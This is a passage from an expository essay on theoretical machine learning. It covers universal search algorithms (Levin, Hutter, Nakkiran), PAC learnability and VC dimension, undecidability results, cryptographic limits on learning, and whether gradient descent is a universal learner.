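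If some program with l bits needs t steps to find and check an answer, the search takes at most 2ˡ × t steps. For a 30-bit program, the slowdown is a factor of about a billion, which turns one second into 34 years. An ordinary computer can work through the programs in rounds, doubling the total time each round. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) gives a short proof, due to Solomonoff, that working in rounds at most doubles the bound.

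The slowdown does not depend on the size of the problem. Suppose a 30-bit program could factor d-digit numbers in d² steps, while the best method anyone knew took 2ᵈ steps. Levin's search would be faster than the known method for numbers with 41 or more digits, even if nobody ever discovered the program.

However, being slower by at most a constant factor is a loose standard. A cruder search gives the first program every second step, the second program every second step of those that remain, and so on, so program k runs 2ᵏ times slower than it would alone. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, shows that this search is at most a constant factor slower than the more careful one, because it runs the careful search as one of its programs. By the long-run standard the two are equally good, although Hutter would use the careful one in practice.

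### Hutter's search for proofs

Hutter's paper also describes an algorithm that replaces the factor 2ˡ with 5 and works even when answers are hard to check. The user supplies a formal specification of the problem, which can be a slow program that solves it. The algorithm spends 10 percent of its time searching all the proofs in a formal system for proofs that a program solves the problem within a stated time bound. It spends another 10 percent calculating these time bounds for the given input. With the other 80 percent, it runs the program with the lowest bound so far for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, until a run finishes.

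For every program p that has such a proof, the total time on input x is at most

5t(x) + d·s(x) + c,

where t(x) is the proven time bound for p and s(x) is the time it takes to calculate t(x). The constants d and c depend on p but not on x. If p has a bits, the program that calculates the bound has b bits and the proof has r bits, then d = 40 × 2^(a + b), and c is 40 × 2^(r + 1) times a quantity that grows like r².

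Hutter illustrates the theorem with matrix multiplication. The standard method takes about 2n³ steps to multiply two n × n matrices, and a faster one takes a number of steps proportional to n^2.81. When he wrote, nobody knew whether a method proportional to n² log n existed. If one does, and there is a proof of its correctness and speed, Hutter's algorithm already takes at most five times as long as that method, apart from lower-order terms.

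The problem is the lower-order terms. For a proof of only 1,000 bits, c is about 10³⁰³ before the r² factor. Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* reports that Hutter could bring the factor of 5 arbitrarily close to 1, but this does not reduce c. Chedid claims a version with no large added constant. His analysis assumes that the search ends within the time bound of the program it finds. This leaves out the time needed to reach the proof, so the analysis seems to hide the constant rather than remove it.

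The theorem also has to be restricted to programs with proofs. Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program, because for every program that solves them, another is much faster. Hutter thinks the restriction matters little in practice, since people who design an algorithm for a well-specified problem can usually prove that it works. The formal system cannot prove that Hutter's own algorithm is correct, because it would then also prove its own consistency, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out such a proof.

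Hutter concedes that the theorem doesn't help with poorly specified problems. Most learning problems are poorly specified. For example, nobody can write a formal specification of which photographs show a cat, so a program that identifies them can't be proved correct.

### Nakkiran's learner

Although nobody can check a classifier the way they check a factorisation, they can estimate its error on examples it has not seen. Nakkiran (2021), in *Turing-Universal Learners with Optimal Scaling Laws*, uses such estimates in place of Levin's check. Given n labelled examples, the learner works as follows:

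1. Set aside 1 percent of the examples.
2. Take the first log n programs from a fixed list of all programs, with shorter programs first.
3. Run each program on the other 99 percent of the examples for at most T(n) steps, where T is a limit the user has chosen, such as n². A program that finishes in time may return a classifier.
4. Measure each classifier's error on the examples set aside, and return the classifier with the lowest error.

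With logarithms to base 2, a million examples are enough for 19 programs. The whole procedure takes T(n) steps multiplied by a power of log n. Another version runs the programs in parallel with no time limit set by the user, and returns the best classifier so far whenever the user stops it.

The guarantee holds for every distribution from which the examples are independent draws. Take any rival that keeps to the time limit, and let G(n) be its expected error after n examples. For large enough n, the expected error of Nakkiran's learner is at most

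G(0.99n) + 15√(log log n / n).

The proof compares each classifier's true error with its error on the m = n/100 examples set aside. For a single classifier, the difference is typically no more than 1/(2√m). For K classifiers, the largest difference, ε, has an expected value of at most √(ln(2K) / (2m)). The learner picks the classifier with the lowest measured error, which can look better than it is by at most ε. The classifier that is truly best can look worse than it is by at most ε, so the learner's choice is at most 2ε worse than the best. Substituting K = log n and m = n/100 into the bound on 2ε gives the second term of the guarantee, slightly simplified for very large n. The first term contains 0.99n because the programs train on only 99 percent of the data.

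With a million examples and 19 programs, 2ε is about 2.7 percentage points. With a billion examples it is less than 0.1.

Suppose a competing algorithm's error is at most C/n^α, with α below ½. The added term shrinks faster than C/n^α, so the learner's error falls at the same rate, with a constant at most about 1 percent larger than C. Nakkiran concludes that algorithm design is "a solved problem" in terms of asymptotic rates.

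The guarantee does not extend to much faster learning curves, such as the exponential curves of the learner that memorises labels. A classifier with an error of 50/n has about a 60 percent chance of making no mistakes on n/100 examples, so the learner cannot reliably tell it from a perfect one. So even for asymptotic rates, the problem is solved only down to errors of about 1/√n.

### Saving time and data at once

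Oded Goldreich and Dana Ron had already applied Levin's search to learning in *A Universal Learning Algorithm* (1997). They describe a single learner that learns every class of rules in time proportional to what the best learner for that class takes. In the published version, they also claimed that this learner was optimal in the number of examples. They withdrew the claim in 2008, after David Soloveichik showed that it could not be true.

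Soloveichik (2008), in *Statistical Learning of Arbitrary Computable Classifiers*, considers learners that must handle every computable labelling rule and can choose when to stop taking examples. If a learner had a way to determine which programs eventually stop, it could test the programs one at a time and return the first that fits the examples. If the true rule were program number 1,000, the learner would need at most 1,731 examples to get an error below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, whatever the distribution of examples.

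A computable learner cannot determine which programs are worth waiting for, so it eventually has to move on to later ones. It needs more examples to test those, because having more candidates raises the risk that a bad one fits by luck. Soloveichik proves that every computable learner of this kind wastes examples. For each such learner, there is a labelling rule for which no number of examples is enough under all distributions. The rule simulates the learner and chooses labels that prolong its search.

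Nakkiran's learner avoids this problem because it stops running any program that exceeds the time limit. Its guarantee therefore doesn't cover algorithms that need more time.

### How large n has to be

The guarantee for a rival begins when it is among the first log n programs. The first program with L bits is at about position 2ᴸ in the list, so n must be about 2 to the power 2ᴸ. For a 5-bit program, this is about 4 billion examples. For a 10-bit program, which is barely longer than one character of text, it is about 10³⁰⁸.

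Nakkiran says the learner will eventually match methods such as a standard image-recognition network, the language model GPT-3 fine-tuned on the data, and any non-quantum learning method that someone may invent. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so a program that contains them has over a trillion bits. But with any dataset that people could collect, the learner chooses among a few programs too short to do anything interesting. Nakkiran says the learner is unlikely ever to be useful and calls it a demonstration of the pitfalls of purely asymptotic analysis.

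If the user put a favourite method at the top of the list, the learner would match it almost at once, to within the margin 2ε. But the ordering would then be the inductive bias, and the theorem provides no way to choose it. The same problem arises in choosing the universal machine for Solomonoff's predictor.

The main difficulty is computation rather than statistics. If the learner tested a million programs instead of 19 on a million examples, the margin would only rise from 2.7 to 5.4 percentage points, but the running time would rise more than 50,000-fold. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound for a learner that tries programs in order of length and returns the first that fits all its examples. By this bound, if some program of 100 characters labels every item correctly, about 10,000 examples are enough for an error of at most 5 percent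 with 95 percent confidence. But the learner may have to try about 5 × 10²¹⁰ programs before it finds one that fits.

### Why this does not contradict the no-free-lunch theorems

Nakkiran gives two reasons why a single learner can be asymptotically as good as any other despite the theorems that rule out a universal learner. One is that the theorems fix the number of examples before choosing a bad problem, whereas Nakkiran's guarantee is pointwise, meaning that it fixes the problem first and then lets the number of examples grow. With a million examples, the learner hasn't yet reached the programs beyond the nineteenth, which some problems require, but it will reach each of them given enough data.

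The other reason is that the rivals must be computable. Each rival is then one program with a fixed position in the list, and log n eventually exceeds that position. If a rival could use a new table of answers for every sample size, no single program would describe it, and the learner might never do as well.

The rival may still contain the answer to the particular problem, which made "solvable" almost meaningless in earlier definitions. The word is more meaningful here because a longer answer takes more data to reach. The guarantee is also relative, like Schurz's, so it means little if every rival does badly.

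### The commenter's equation

Nakkiran's learner supplies more than the "equation" in the definition that the commenter on *The Limits of Learning Theory* proposed. The learner is completely defined and a program can run it, unlike Solomonoff's formula.

It also arguably covers "all solvable problems", if a problem is solvable to the extent that some program can solve it within the time limit. But the examples must be independent draws, and the learner must be able to estimate the loss from a sample. This excludes sequences like 010101... and problems where the learner's actions affect what it sees next.

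The terms "super powerful" and "with speed" overstate what the learner can do in practice. It is quick to run, and its error eventually falls as fast as the best rival's, provided that the rival's error falls no faster than about 1/√n. Until then, it can be far worse than a sensibly chosen simple method. With a realistic amount of data, the learner would predict almost nothing about the world.

### Shrinking the constants

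Levin himself joked that "only math nerds would consider 2⁵⁰⁰ finite". Schmidhuber, who quotes the joke, argues that constants this large have no meaning in our universe. He also argues that Levin's and Hutter's algorithms miss an obvious way to save time, because they start every new problem from scratch.

In 1985, Solomonoff suggested a remedy that Chedid thinks deserves to be better known. A machine can store its solutions to earlier problems and let new programs refer to them by short names. If a 300-bit program consists of three stored parts with 10-bit names, its length falls to 30 bits, and the slowdown of Levin's search falls from 2³⁰⁰ to 2³⁰.

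Schmidhuber's program, OOPS, implements a version of this. It spends half its time on programs that begin with its most recent successful program, and the other half on new ones. In one experiment, it first learned to write k ones followed by k twos, for every k up to 30, which took about 0.3 days on a personal computer. It then took a few more days to find a program that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle for up to 30 disks. With 30 disks, the shortest solution has over a billion moves. Reusing its earlier work made part of the search about 1,000 times faster. But the programming language included instructions designed for the puzzle, so some of the knowledge came from Schmidhuber.

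In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) calculate how much experience can speed up the search for a solution when answers are easy to check. If past data shorten the description of the solution by n bits, the search can become at most 2ⁿ times faster. Data that shorten it from 300 bits to 30, for example, allow a speed-up of up to 2²⁷⁰. The speed-up also cannot exceed 2ᴷ, where K is the Kolmogorov complexity of the process that generates the data and the tasks. Training therefore helps little when that process is very simple, because a search that tries short programs first would soon find the solutions anyway.

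*The program is still there* (Silva, 2026) studies searches that get information about a candidate program only from its score, which measures how much of a target sequence the program reproduces. Under fairly strict conditions, including that only one program in the search space generates the target, each bit of structure built into the search removes at most one bit of the remaining search. A search can avoid this limit by examining the data directly. In one family of programs with 30 hidden settings, a search by score needs about 540 million tries on average, while a few arithmetic operations per setting recover all the settings from the first output. But such shortcuts work only for some targets. Silva's system, which uses both approaches, found programs for 606 of 2,095 distinct sequences. Each program had to be shorter than the data and correctly predict terms that the system had not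 seen.

The most practical successor to these methods, by Singhal and colleagues, uses a language model to propose candidate programs. It then selects one by its error on held-out examples, as Nakkiran's learner does. The number of candidates needed is roughly proportional to 1/p, where p is the probability that a proposal is good. If one proposal in five is good, 17 proposals are enough for a 97.5 percent chance of at least one good candidate, however long the program is.

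In their experiments, the model proposed up to five programs based on 100 labelled examples, and they used another 100 examples to choose between them. With GPT-5-Thinking and access to tools, the selected program was right on every test item in 10 of 13 tasks, including recognising 100-digit prime numbers. Neural networks trained on the same 200 examples mostly did little better than guessing. These results are much better than the theory guarantees, since the guaranteed margin with 17 candidates and 100 held-out examples is about 38 percentage points.

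This approach has no universal guarantee, since the language model may never propose the right program. Most of the tasks also involved standard textbook algorithms. Accuracy fell to 81 percent on deciding whether a number plus 47 was prime, and was no better than chance on a task built from a cryptographic function. Adding the model's proposals to Nakkiran's list of candidates would restore the long-run guarantee and barely change the margin. But the good results on real datasets would still come from the language model, because the programs that provide the guarantee would never be selected.

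Other researchers have changed the standard. *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Succinct Learning Algorithms* (2022) introduced the term "Turing-optimal" for a learner that runs in polynomial time and approximately matches every constant-size learning program that also runs in polynomial time. This definition limits how the running time grows but still hides a large constant, because trying every program of s bits multiplies the work by about 2ˢ, and s is treated as fixed. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) instead considers all programs of length at most S that finish within T steps. With S and T explicit, a theorem can specify how much data and computation a learner needs for the whole class, without relying on its long-run behavior.

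## Solving a stated class of problems with limited data and time

Nakkiran's learner eventually matches every rival, but its guarantee is of little use to someone with a million examples. Statistical learning theory covers fewer problems but gives definite numbers for them. The user states a class of rules, a target error and an acceptable risk of failure, and a theorem gives a sufficient number of examples. Solving machine learning in this sense means working out which classes a learner can handle, how many examples it needs, which method it should use and how long that method takes.

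### Valiant's definition

In *A Theory of the Learnable*, Valiant (1984) wanted machines that provably learn whole classes of useful concepts in a feasible number of steps. In the usual modern definition, a class H of rules is PAC learnable if there are a learner and a function m(ε, δ) that meet the following condition. For any ε and δ between 0 and 1, any distribution of items, and any rule in H that labels them, the learner needs only m(ε, δ) independent examples to return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a classifier with an error of at most ε. In the agnostic version, the labels need not follow any rule in H, and the classifier's error may exceed that of the best rule in H by at most ε.

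"Approximately" refers to ε, which the learner needs because rare items may never appear in the data. "Probably" refers to δ, which it needs because an unlucky sample may consist of one item repeated many times. Valiant illustrated the idea with an urn that holds S kinds of marbles in unknown proportions. After 2h(S + ln h) draws, the kinds not yet drawn make up less than 1/h of the urn, with probability greater than 1 − 1/h. For 50 kinds and h = 100, about 10,900 draws are enough. Missing the remaining kinds matters little because the learner will rarely meet them later.

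Valiant also required the learner to run in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Later authors often treat this requirement separately from the amount of data needed, and the theorems about data hold even for learners with unlimited computing time.

### How many examples a finite class needs

Suppose that H contains |H| rules, one of which gives all the correct labels, and that the learner returns any rule that fits all m examples. A rule with an error above ε labels a random example correctly with probability less than 1 − ε. It therefore fits all m examples with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such bad rules, so the probability that any of them fits the data is at most |H|e^(−εm). This is no more than δ if

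m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε.

For a class of 2²⁰ (about a million) rules, a maximum error of 1 percent and 95 percent confidence, the formula gives (13.86 + 3.00)/0.01, or 1,686 examples. The formula does not depend on the distribution of items, so the user can calculate this number before seeing any data.

The number of examples required grows with the logarithm of the size of the class, so squaring the number of rules to about a trillion raises the requirement only to 3,073 examples. Halving the permitted error doubles the requirement.

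### VC dimension

The formula doesn't help with infinite classes, although some of them are easy to learn. For rules that label numbers below some cut-off as 1 and those above it as 0, 369 examples are enough for the same accuracy and confidence. The number of examples needed depends on how many different labellings the rules can produce on a finite set of items.

A class shatters a set of items if its rules produce every possible labelling of that set. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set the class shatters. Cut-off rules can give a single number either label, but they can't label the smaller of two numbers 0 and the larger one 1, so their VC dimension is 1. Rules that label an interval 1 and everything outside it 0 have VC dimension 2, because no interval contains the outer two of three numbers without the middle one. If a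 class shatters arbitrarily large sets, its VC dimension is infinite.

A class is PAC learnable exactly if its VC dimension is finite. This result is called the fundamental theorem of statistical learning, and it assumes a mild technical condition that always holds if the set of possible items is countable. *Find a witness or shatter* (Delle Rose, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2023) credits the theorem to Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971) and Blumer and colleagues (1989). Empirical risk minimisation, which returns the rule with the fewest mistakes on the data, learns every PAC learnable class.

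One half of the theorem follows from the textbook no-free-lunch theorem. If the VC dimension is infinite, then for any sample size m the class shatters some set of 2m items. This means every labelling of those items is possible, which is all the no-free-lunch proof requires.

The other half relies on Sauer's lemma, which limits a class of VC dimension d to at most 1 + m + ... + C(m, d) labellings of m items, where C(m, d) is the number of ways to choose d of the m items. Intervals, for example, can produce only 500,501 of the roughly 10³⁰¹ possible labellings of 1,000 numbers. An infinite class with a small VC dimension therefore behaves much like a finite one on any sample.

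For yes-or-no labels, learning theory gives a remarkably complete answer. The VC dimension d of a class of rules determines both whether the class can be learned and roughly how much data that takes. When some rule in the class is perfect, the best error guarantee that holds across all such problems is proportional to d/n after n examples. The guarantee depends on the class, and the user still has to choose one that suits the problem.

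### Learnability that no proof can settle

Ben-David and colleagues found a learning problem, called "estimating the maximum", for which no comparable answer exists. Sterkenburg (2022) discusses their result in *On characterizations of learnability with computable learners*.

An unknown distribution gives all its probability to finitely many points between 0 and 1. The learner sees independent draws from it and must name a finite set of points that contains at least two thirds of the probability. If the points were whole numbers, the learner could name every number up to the largest one drawn. After n draws, the chance that the next draw is larger than all of them is at most 1/(n + 1), so a few draws would be enough.

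This works because each whole number has only finitely many others below it. No ordering of the points between 0 and 1 has this property, because there are too many of them. If the set of real numbers has the next infinite size after that of the whole numbers, one can order the points so that each has only countably many before it, meaning one can number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. A learner can then work in two stages, using one draw to select a countable set and another to select a finite part of it. Each additional infinite size requires one more stage. The problem is learnable exactly if there are only finitely many infinite sizes between the whole numbers and the real numbers. The standard axioms of set theory (ZFC) can neither prove nor refute this, so they can't settle whether the problem is learnable.

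Ben-David and colleagues concluded that no quantity like the VC dimension can characterise learnability in general. They attributed this to the usual definition, which requires only that a learner exist as a mathematical function, not as an algorithm. The result has little effect on practice. Kalociński and Steifer (2025), in *Computable universal online learning*, point out that computers work with items that can be numbered, such as images and bit strings, and that for any such collection it works to output every item up to the highest-numbered one drawn.

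Requiring everything to be computable still does not make learnability decidable. *From Undecidability of Non-Triviality and Finiteness to Undecidability of Learnability* (Caro, 2021) shows how to build a class of rules from any program M. Roughly, the construction goes through a list of the rules that assign the label 1 to only finitely many whole numbers, adding them to the class for as long as M runs. If M stops, the class is finite and therefore PAC learnable. If M never stops, the class eventually includes every rule on the list, so it shatters every finite set and isn't learnable. A procedure that could decide whether any given class is learnable could therefore decide whether any given program stops, which is impossible.

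A similar construction defines the class using a search for a contradiction in a formal system. The class stays trivial unless the search finds one, so it is learnable if and only if the system is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system that is strong enough can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that the class is learnable.

Sterkenburg's more general argument covers many definitions of learnability. For some families of classes, even an oracle that could tell which programs stop would not be enough to decide PAC learnability. For infinitely many classes, ZFC cannot settle whether the class is PAC learnable, assuming that everything ZFC proves about whole numbers is true. But Sterkenburg considers this less troubling than the earlier result. Most specialists think that statements about whole numbers are true or false even if no one can prove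 them, while it is much more controversial whether the same holds for statements about infinite sizes.

Caro concludes from the results that nobody can fully automate how new learning models are assessed. That is correct for a procedure that has to handle every class a program can describe, but people can still prove that a particular class is learnable, as with cut-offs and intervals.

### Learnable classes that no program can learn

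Even a class of VC dimension 1 may have no computable learner, as Sterkenburg proved for a class that Agarwal and colleagues had proposed. The items to be labelled are numbered programs. For each whole number s, the class has a rule that labels a program 1 if it stops within s steps when given its own number as input, and 0 otherwise. Each label can be computed by running the program for s steps.

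As s grows, labels can change from 0 to 1 but never back. If program A stops before program B, no rule labels A with 0 and B with 1. The class therefore can't shatter two items, so the fundamental theorem guarantees that some learner exists.

If that learner were computable, the construction in the no-free-lunch theorem would give a program that takes any sufficiently large set of items and finds a labelling on which the learner does badly. No rule in the class could produce this labelling, because the learner succeeds on every rule in the class. But one can write a set of programs that each run this procedure on the whole set, find their own label, and stop if it is 1 or run forever if it is 0. For large enough s, a rule in the class then produces exactly this labelling, which is a contradiction.

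Delle Rose and colleagues proved that a class has a computable learner if and only if its effective VC dimension is finite. If a class has VC dimension k, any k + 1 items have some labelling that no rule in the class produces. The effective VC dimension is the smallest k for which a program can find such a labelling, given any k + 1 items. Every class with finite effective VC dimension is contained in a learnable class for which a program can carry out empirical risk minimisation.

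Their result allows the learner to return rules from outside the original class. They also construct a class that has computable learners that return only rules from the class itself, but for each of these learners the required number of examples grows too fast for any computable function to bound. Some fixed number of examples is enough for each level of accuracy, yet no program can compute a sufficient number for every level.

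More recent work extends the theory beyond yes-or-no labels and independent examples. *On the Computability of Multiclass PAC Learning* (Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner, 2025) characterises computable learnability for any finite number of labels, using a computable version of the Natarajan dimension, which generalises the VC dimension. Kalociński and Steifer study the online setting, where an opponent chooses items and labels one at a time and the learner must eventually stop making mistakes. If a program can list the rules in a class, and some learner has a fixed limit on its mistakes, then a computable learner also has such a limit. This fails without a fixed limit. They give a listable class that some learner can master with finitely many mistakes but no computable learner can.

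The difficulty is that the opponent never has to commit to a rule. It can follow a labelling outside the class, as long as each finite part of it agrees with some rule in the class, and this labelling may be incomputable. For listable classes, a computable learner exists exactly if a program can produce a list that includes every labelling the opponent could follow. This condition resembles the one for computable sequence prediction.

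### Learning curves for one fixed problem

The VC dimension describes uniform guarantees, so it can be misleading about a single problem. If the most accurate wrong rule in a finite class H has an error of ε, the probability that any wrong rule fits n examples is at most |H|(1 − ε)ⁿ. With 2²⁰ rules and an ε of 5 percent, this bound is less than 1 in 100,000 after 500 examples, and it keeps falling exponentially. The best uniform guarantee on error falls only in proportion to 1/n, because for each n there may be another problem on which some wrong rule has an error of about 1/n and is still likely to fit the data.

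Bousquet and colleagues asked how fast the error can fall if the constants may depend on the problem. They proved that, apart from a few trivial cases, the optimal rate for every class is exponential, proportional to 1/n, or arbitrarily slow. They assumed that the class contains rules with errors arbitrarily close to zero.

A questioning game determines which rate applies. The questioner repeatedly names an item and hears its label, and can choose each item based on the earlier answers. Some rule in the class must agree with all the answers so far. If the questioner has no strategy that keeps both labels possible forever, the optimal rate is exponential. Such a strategy exists for cut-offs on the real numbers, because the questioner can always name a number in the middle of the remaining range. No such strategy exists for cut-offs on the whole numbers, because one of the two possible answers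 to any question leaves only finitely many cut-offs.

To distinguish the other two rates, the questioner names one item in the first round, two in the second, three in the third, and so on. If the questioner can keep every combination of labels possible in every round, the class requires arbitrarily slow rates. Otherwise, a learner can achieve an error proportional to 1/n.

*A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, 2026) removes the assumption that the class contains near-perfect rules. It measures how far the learner's error exceeds that of the best rule in the class, and finds four possible rates at which this excess shrinks. Finite classes still have an exponential rate. For infinite classes, the same two games determine whether the rate is nearly exponential, slightly faster than 1/√n, or arbitrarily slow. The table compares four infinite classes.

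| Class of rules | PAC learnable | Error on a fixed problem, with a near-perfect rule | Excess error on a fixed problem, in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-offs on the whole numbers | yes | exponential | nearly exponential |
| Cut-offs on the real numbers | yes | 1/n | slightly faster than 1/√n |
| Items in separate groups of every size, with any labels in one group and 0 elsewhere | no | exponential | nearly exponential |
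| All rules on the whole numbers | no | arbitrarily slow | arbitrarily slow |

"Nearly exponential" means the learner can achieve rates such as e^(−n^0.99), and others closer to exponential, but not an exponential rate on every problem. "Slightly faster than 1/√n" means the excess error multiplied by √n tends to zero on every problem, but no specific faster rate holds for all of them.

The class of grouped items isn't PAC learnable, yet it has a faster pointwise rate than cut-offs on the real numbers, which are PAC learnable. Which classes count as easy therefore depends on the kind of guarantee. A number like 1,686 can't be calculated from the pointwise rates because their constants are unknown.

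They also require different methods. Empirical risk minimisation always works for PAC learnable classes, but Bousquet and colleagues show that some versions of it learn arbitrarily slowly on classes where an exponential rate is possible. Their own learner for those classes applies a winning strategy for the questioning game to several separate batches of data and combines the resulting classifiers. *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (2025) reports that Hanneke and Xu found four possible rates for empirical risk minimisation when a near-perfect rule exists, log(n)/n and the other three.

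Ideally, one method would guarantee both uniform and pointwise rates. *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation* (2026) studies whether this is possible when each rate is achievable separately. It considers the prediction of numerical values under quadratic loss, using predictors that draw on a given dictionary of functions.

### Few examples but too much time

Learning a class can require little data but be computationally hard, sometimes only because the answer must take a particular form. Suppose items have 100 yes-or-no features and the true rule has the form "(A and B) or (C and D)", where each bracket can contain any number of features or their negations. There are at most 3²⁰⁰ such rules, because each feature can appear as it is, appear negated or be absent in each bracket. By the finite-class formula, about 22,300 examples are therefore enough for an error of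 at most 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. But Pitt and Valiant proved that learning these rules is NP-hard if the answer must have the same form, so an efficient method would also solve a large family of problems that have no known efficient solution.

The difficulty disappears if the learner may write its answer in a different form. The rule above is equivalent to "(A or C) and (A or D) and (B or C) and (B or D)". A learner can start with all 20,100 conditions that contain one or two features or their opposites, and delete each condition that a positive example violates. This is much faster but uses more data, because the class of possible answers now has 2²⁰¹⁰⁰ members, for which the same formula gives about 1.4 million examples.

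Other classes are hard to learn whatever form the learner's answer takes. Valiant suspected this in 1984, because a good secret code is easy to use but hard to work out from examples. Kearns and Valiant proved it for several simple classes, under cryptographic assumptions, in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*.

In public-key cryptography, Alice publishes a method for encrypting messages and keeps the method for decrypting them secret. Eve, an eavesdropper, can use the published method to produce as many pairs of an encrypted message and its original as she wants. These pairs are labelled examples of the decryption rule. If Eve could learn that rule efficiently, she could read everyone else's messages to Alice.

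A small version of the RSA code shows how this becomes a learning problem. Alice publishes the numbers 55 and 3. To send the message 2, Bob cubes it, divides by 55 and sends the remainder, which is 8. Alice decrypts it by raising 8 to a secret power, 27, and again taking the remainder, which gives 2. In the learning problem, the item includes 8 and the numbers produced by repeatedly squaring it and taking the remainder, which are 9, 26, 16, 36 and so on. Since 27 = 16 + 8 + 2 + 1, Alice only has to multiply 36, 16, 9 and 8 and take the remainder. The label is the last binary digit of the original message, which is 0 here.

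With the squares included, a Boolean formula of moderate length can carry out the decryption. Kearns and Valiant prove that a polynomial-time learner for such formulas could break RSA, even if its predictions were only slightly better than guessing. Their proof relies on a theorem by Alexi and colleagues that predicting the last digit of the message slightly better than chance is as hard as recovering the whole message. Kearns and Valiant prove the same for finite automata (simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time) and for shallow threshold circuits, which they describe as simplified neural networks.

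If the public number has 2,048 bits, there are at most 2²⁰⁴⁸ possible secret powers, so about 142,000 examples contain enough information for an error of 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. Langford's infinitely powerful mathematician could try every secret power and keep one that fits the examples, but no known method on an ordinary computer could learn this class in a reasonable time.

A large quantum computer could break RSA, but Kearns and Valiant also describe a general version of the argument for any function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse without a secret. However, the result is about the worst case. It shows that a class contains some rules that are hard to learn, and those rules come from codes designed to resist analysis. It gives no reason to think that recognising cats or translating sentences is equally hard. Valiant concluded that if only simple classes can be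 learned directly, a teacher has to break complicated concepts into simpler ones and teach them in order.

### If no one-way functions exist

In 1984 Valiant also asked whether all interesting classes would be learnable if P equalled NP, meaning that a computer could quickly find a solution whenever it could quickly check one. Rules that small circuits can compute would then be learnable. A computer can quickly check whether a circuit fits the examples, so it could also quickly find the smallest one that fits. The number of small circuits is finite, so the finite-class formula would guarantee a low error.

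In 1990 Russell Impagliazzo and Leonid Levin proved that a slightly different kind of learning, universal extrapolation, can be done efficiently if and only if one-way functions don't exist, which is a weaker assumption. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse on typical outputs, and most of cryptography needs such functions to exist.

*Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) gives a precise form of the theorem. A sampler is a polynomial-time program that turns random bits into an output. Universal extrapolation is possible if, for every sampler, some efficient program can take an output and return random bits that could have produced it. This program must choose among the possible random bits with nearly the correct probabilities, to within an error of one over any chosen polynomial.

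To predict a source, a forecaster can use a sampler that prints only the first part of the source's output. The extrapolator finds random bits that would produce the output seen so far, and running the source on those bits gives a possible continuation. The continuations appear with nearly the same probabilities as under the true source, so the forecaster can repeat the procedure to estimate how likely each value of the next bit is.

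The forecaster doesn't need to know the source. A sampler can pick a program at random, giving shorter programs higher probability, and run it for a limited time. Extrapolating from this sampler is an efficient version of Solomonoff's prediction, restricted to sources that run within the time limit. If one-way functions don't exist, a feasible program could therefore come close to Solomonoff's formula for these sources, which Putnam's argument rules out for sources with no time limit.

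The guarantee bounds only the average discrepancy over everything the sampler might produce, so the discrepancy on a source with an L-bit description can be up to 2ᴸ times larger than the bound. To guarantee a discrepancy below 1 percent on a source with a 20-bit description, the average must be below about 1 in 100 million. The theorem in this form also guarantees success only for infinitely many input lengths, not necessarily all of them, and it lets the extrapolator use different built-in information for each length.

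*On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) connects the same question to the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a polynomial time limit. One-way functions exist exactly if every efficient method for calculating this length fails on a noticeable share of strings. An efficient universal extrapolator is therefore possible exactly if some efficient method calculates this length correctly for nearly all strings, at least for infinitely many string lengths.

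The existence of one-way functions was still an open question when *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* appeared in February 2026. Most cryptographers believe that they exist, which would mean that no efficient learner can learn every rule that a small circuit can compute. If one-way functions don't exist, much of the difficulty of learning disappears, and most codes are insecure.

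### Gradient descent as a universal learner

These limits also apply to neural networks trained in polynomial time, because such training is itself a polynomial-time method. In 2020 Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon proved that for any learner that runs in polynomial time, there is a network of polynomial size that does about as well when trained by stochastic gradient descent. Their result uses the version of this standard training method that adjusts the weights after each example.

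Abbe and Sandon's proof builds the other learner into the network. An efficient learner repeatedly reads an example and updates its memory, and a circuit of moderate size can calculate each update. Abbe and Sandon set the network's initial connections so that one part of the network calculates the update and certain weights serve as memory. They arrange the rest so that each step of gradient descent changes those weights as the other learner would change its memory.

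The order and size of the training steps affect what a network can learn. Suppose each item has 100 bits and the label says whether the number of ones in some secret set of positions is odd. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible rules, so by the finite-class formula 7,232 examples are enough. A computer can quickly find a rule that fits them, because each example is a linear equation about the secret set. Abbe and Sandon's network can therefore learn these rules. But they prove that if each step of gradient descent averages over very many examples and includes a small amount of noise, it fails on such rules as the number of bits grows. When all items are equally likely, any two different rules agree on exactly half of them, so the averaged gradients are almost the same whatever the secret set is, and the noise hides the remaining difference.

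The theorem rules out one explanation for why neural networks fail, which is that gradient descent is inherently weaker than other efficient methods, but it doesn't explain why they succeed. Engineers usually start with random weights in a standard architecture, whereas Abbe and Sandon's initial weights already contain a complete learning algorithm. That algorithm supplies the inductive bias, and gradient descent only runs the algorithm. The initial weights could even encode Nakkiran's learner with a polynomial time limit, but the network would need as much data as the learner itself before it did anything useful.

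## Predicting how a given learning method will perform

Some theorists start from a learning method that people already use and try to calculate how well it will perform. Abbe and Sandon's theorem about gradient descent, by contrast, gives no way to predict the error of an ordinary network. James Simon, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and the company Imbue, has proposed that a learning rule counts as solved when a simple set of equations gives its test error from the structure of the task and the number of examples.

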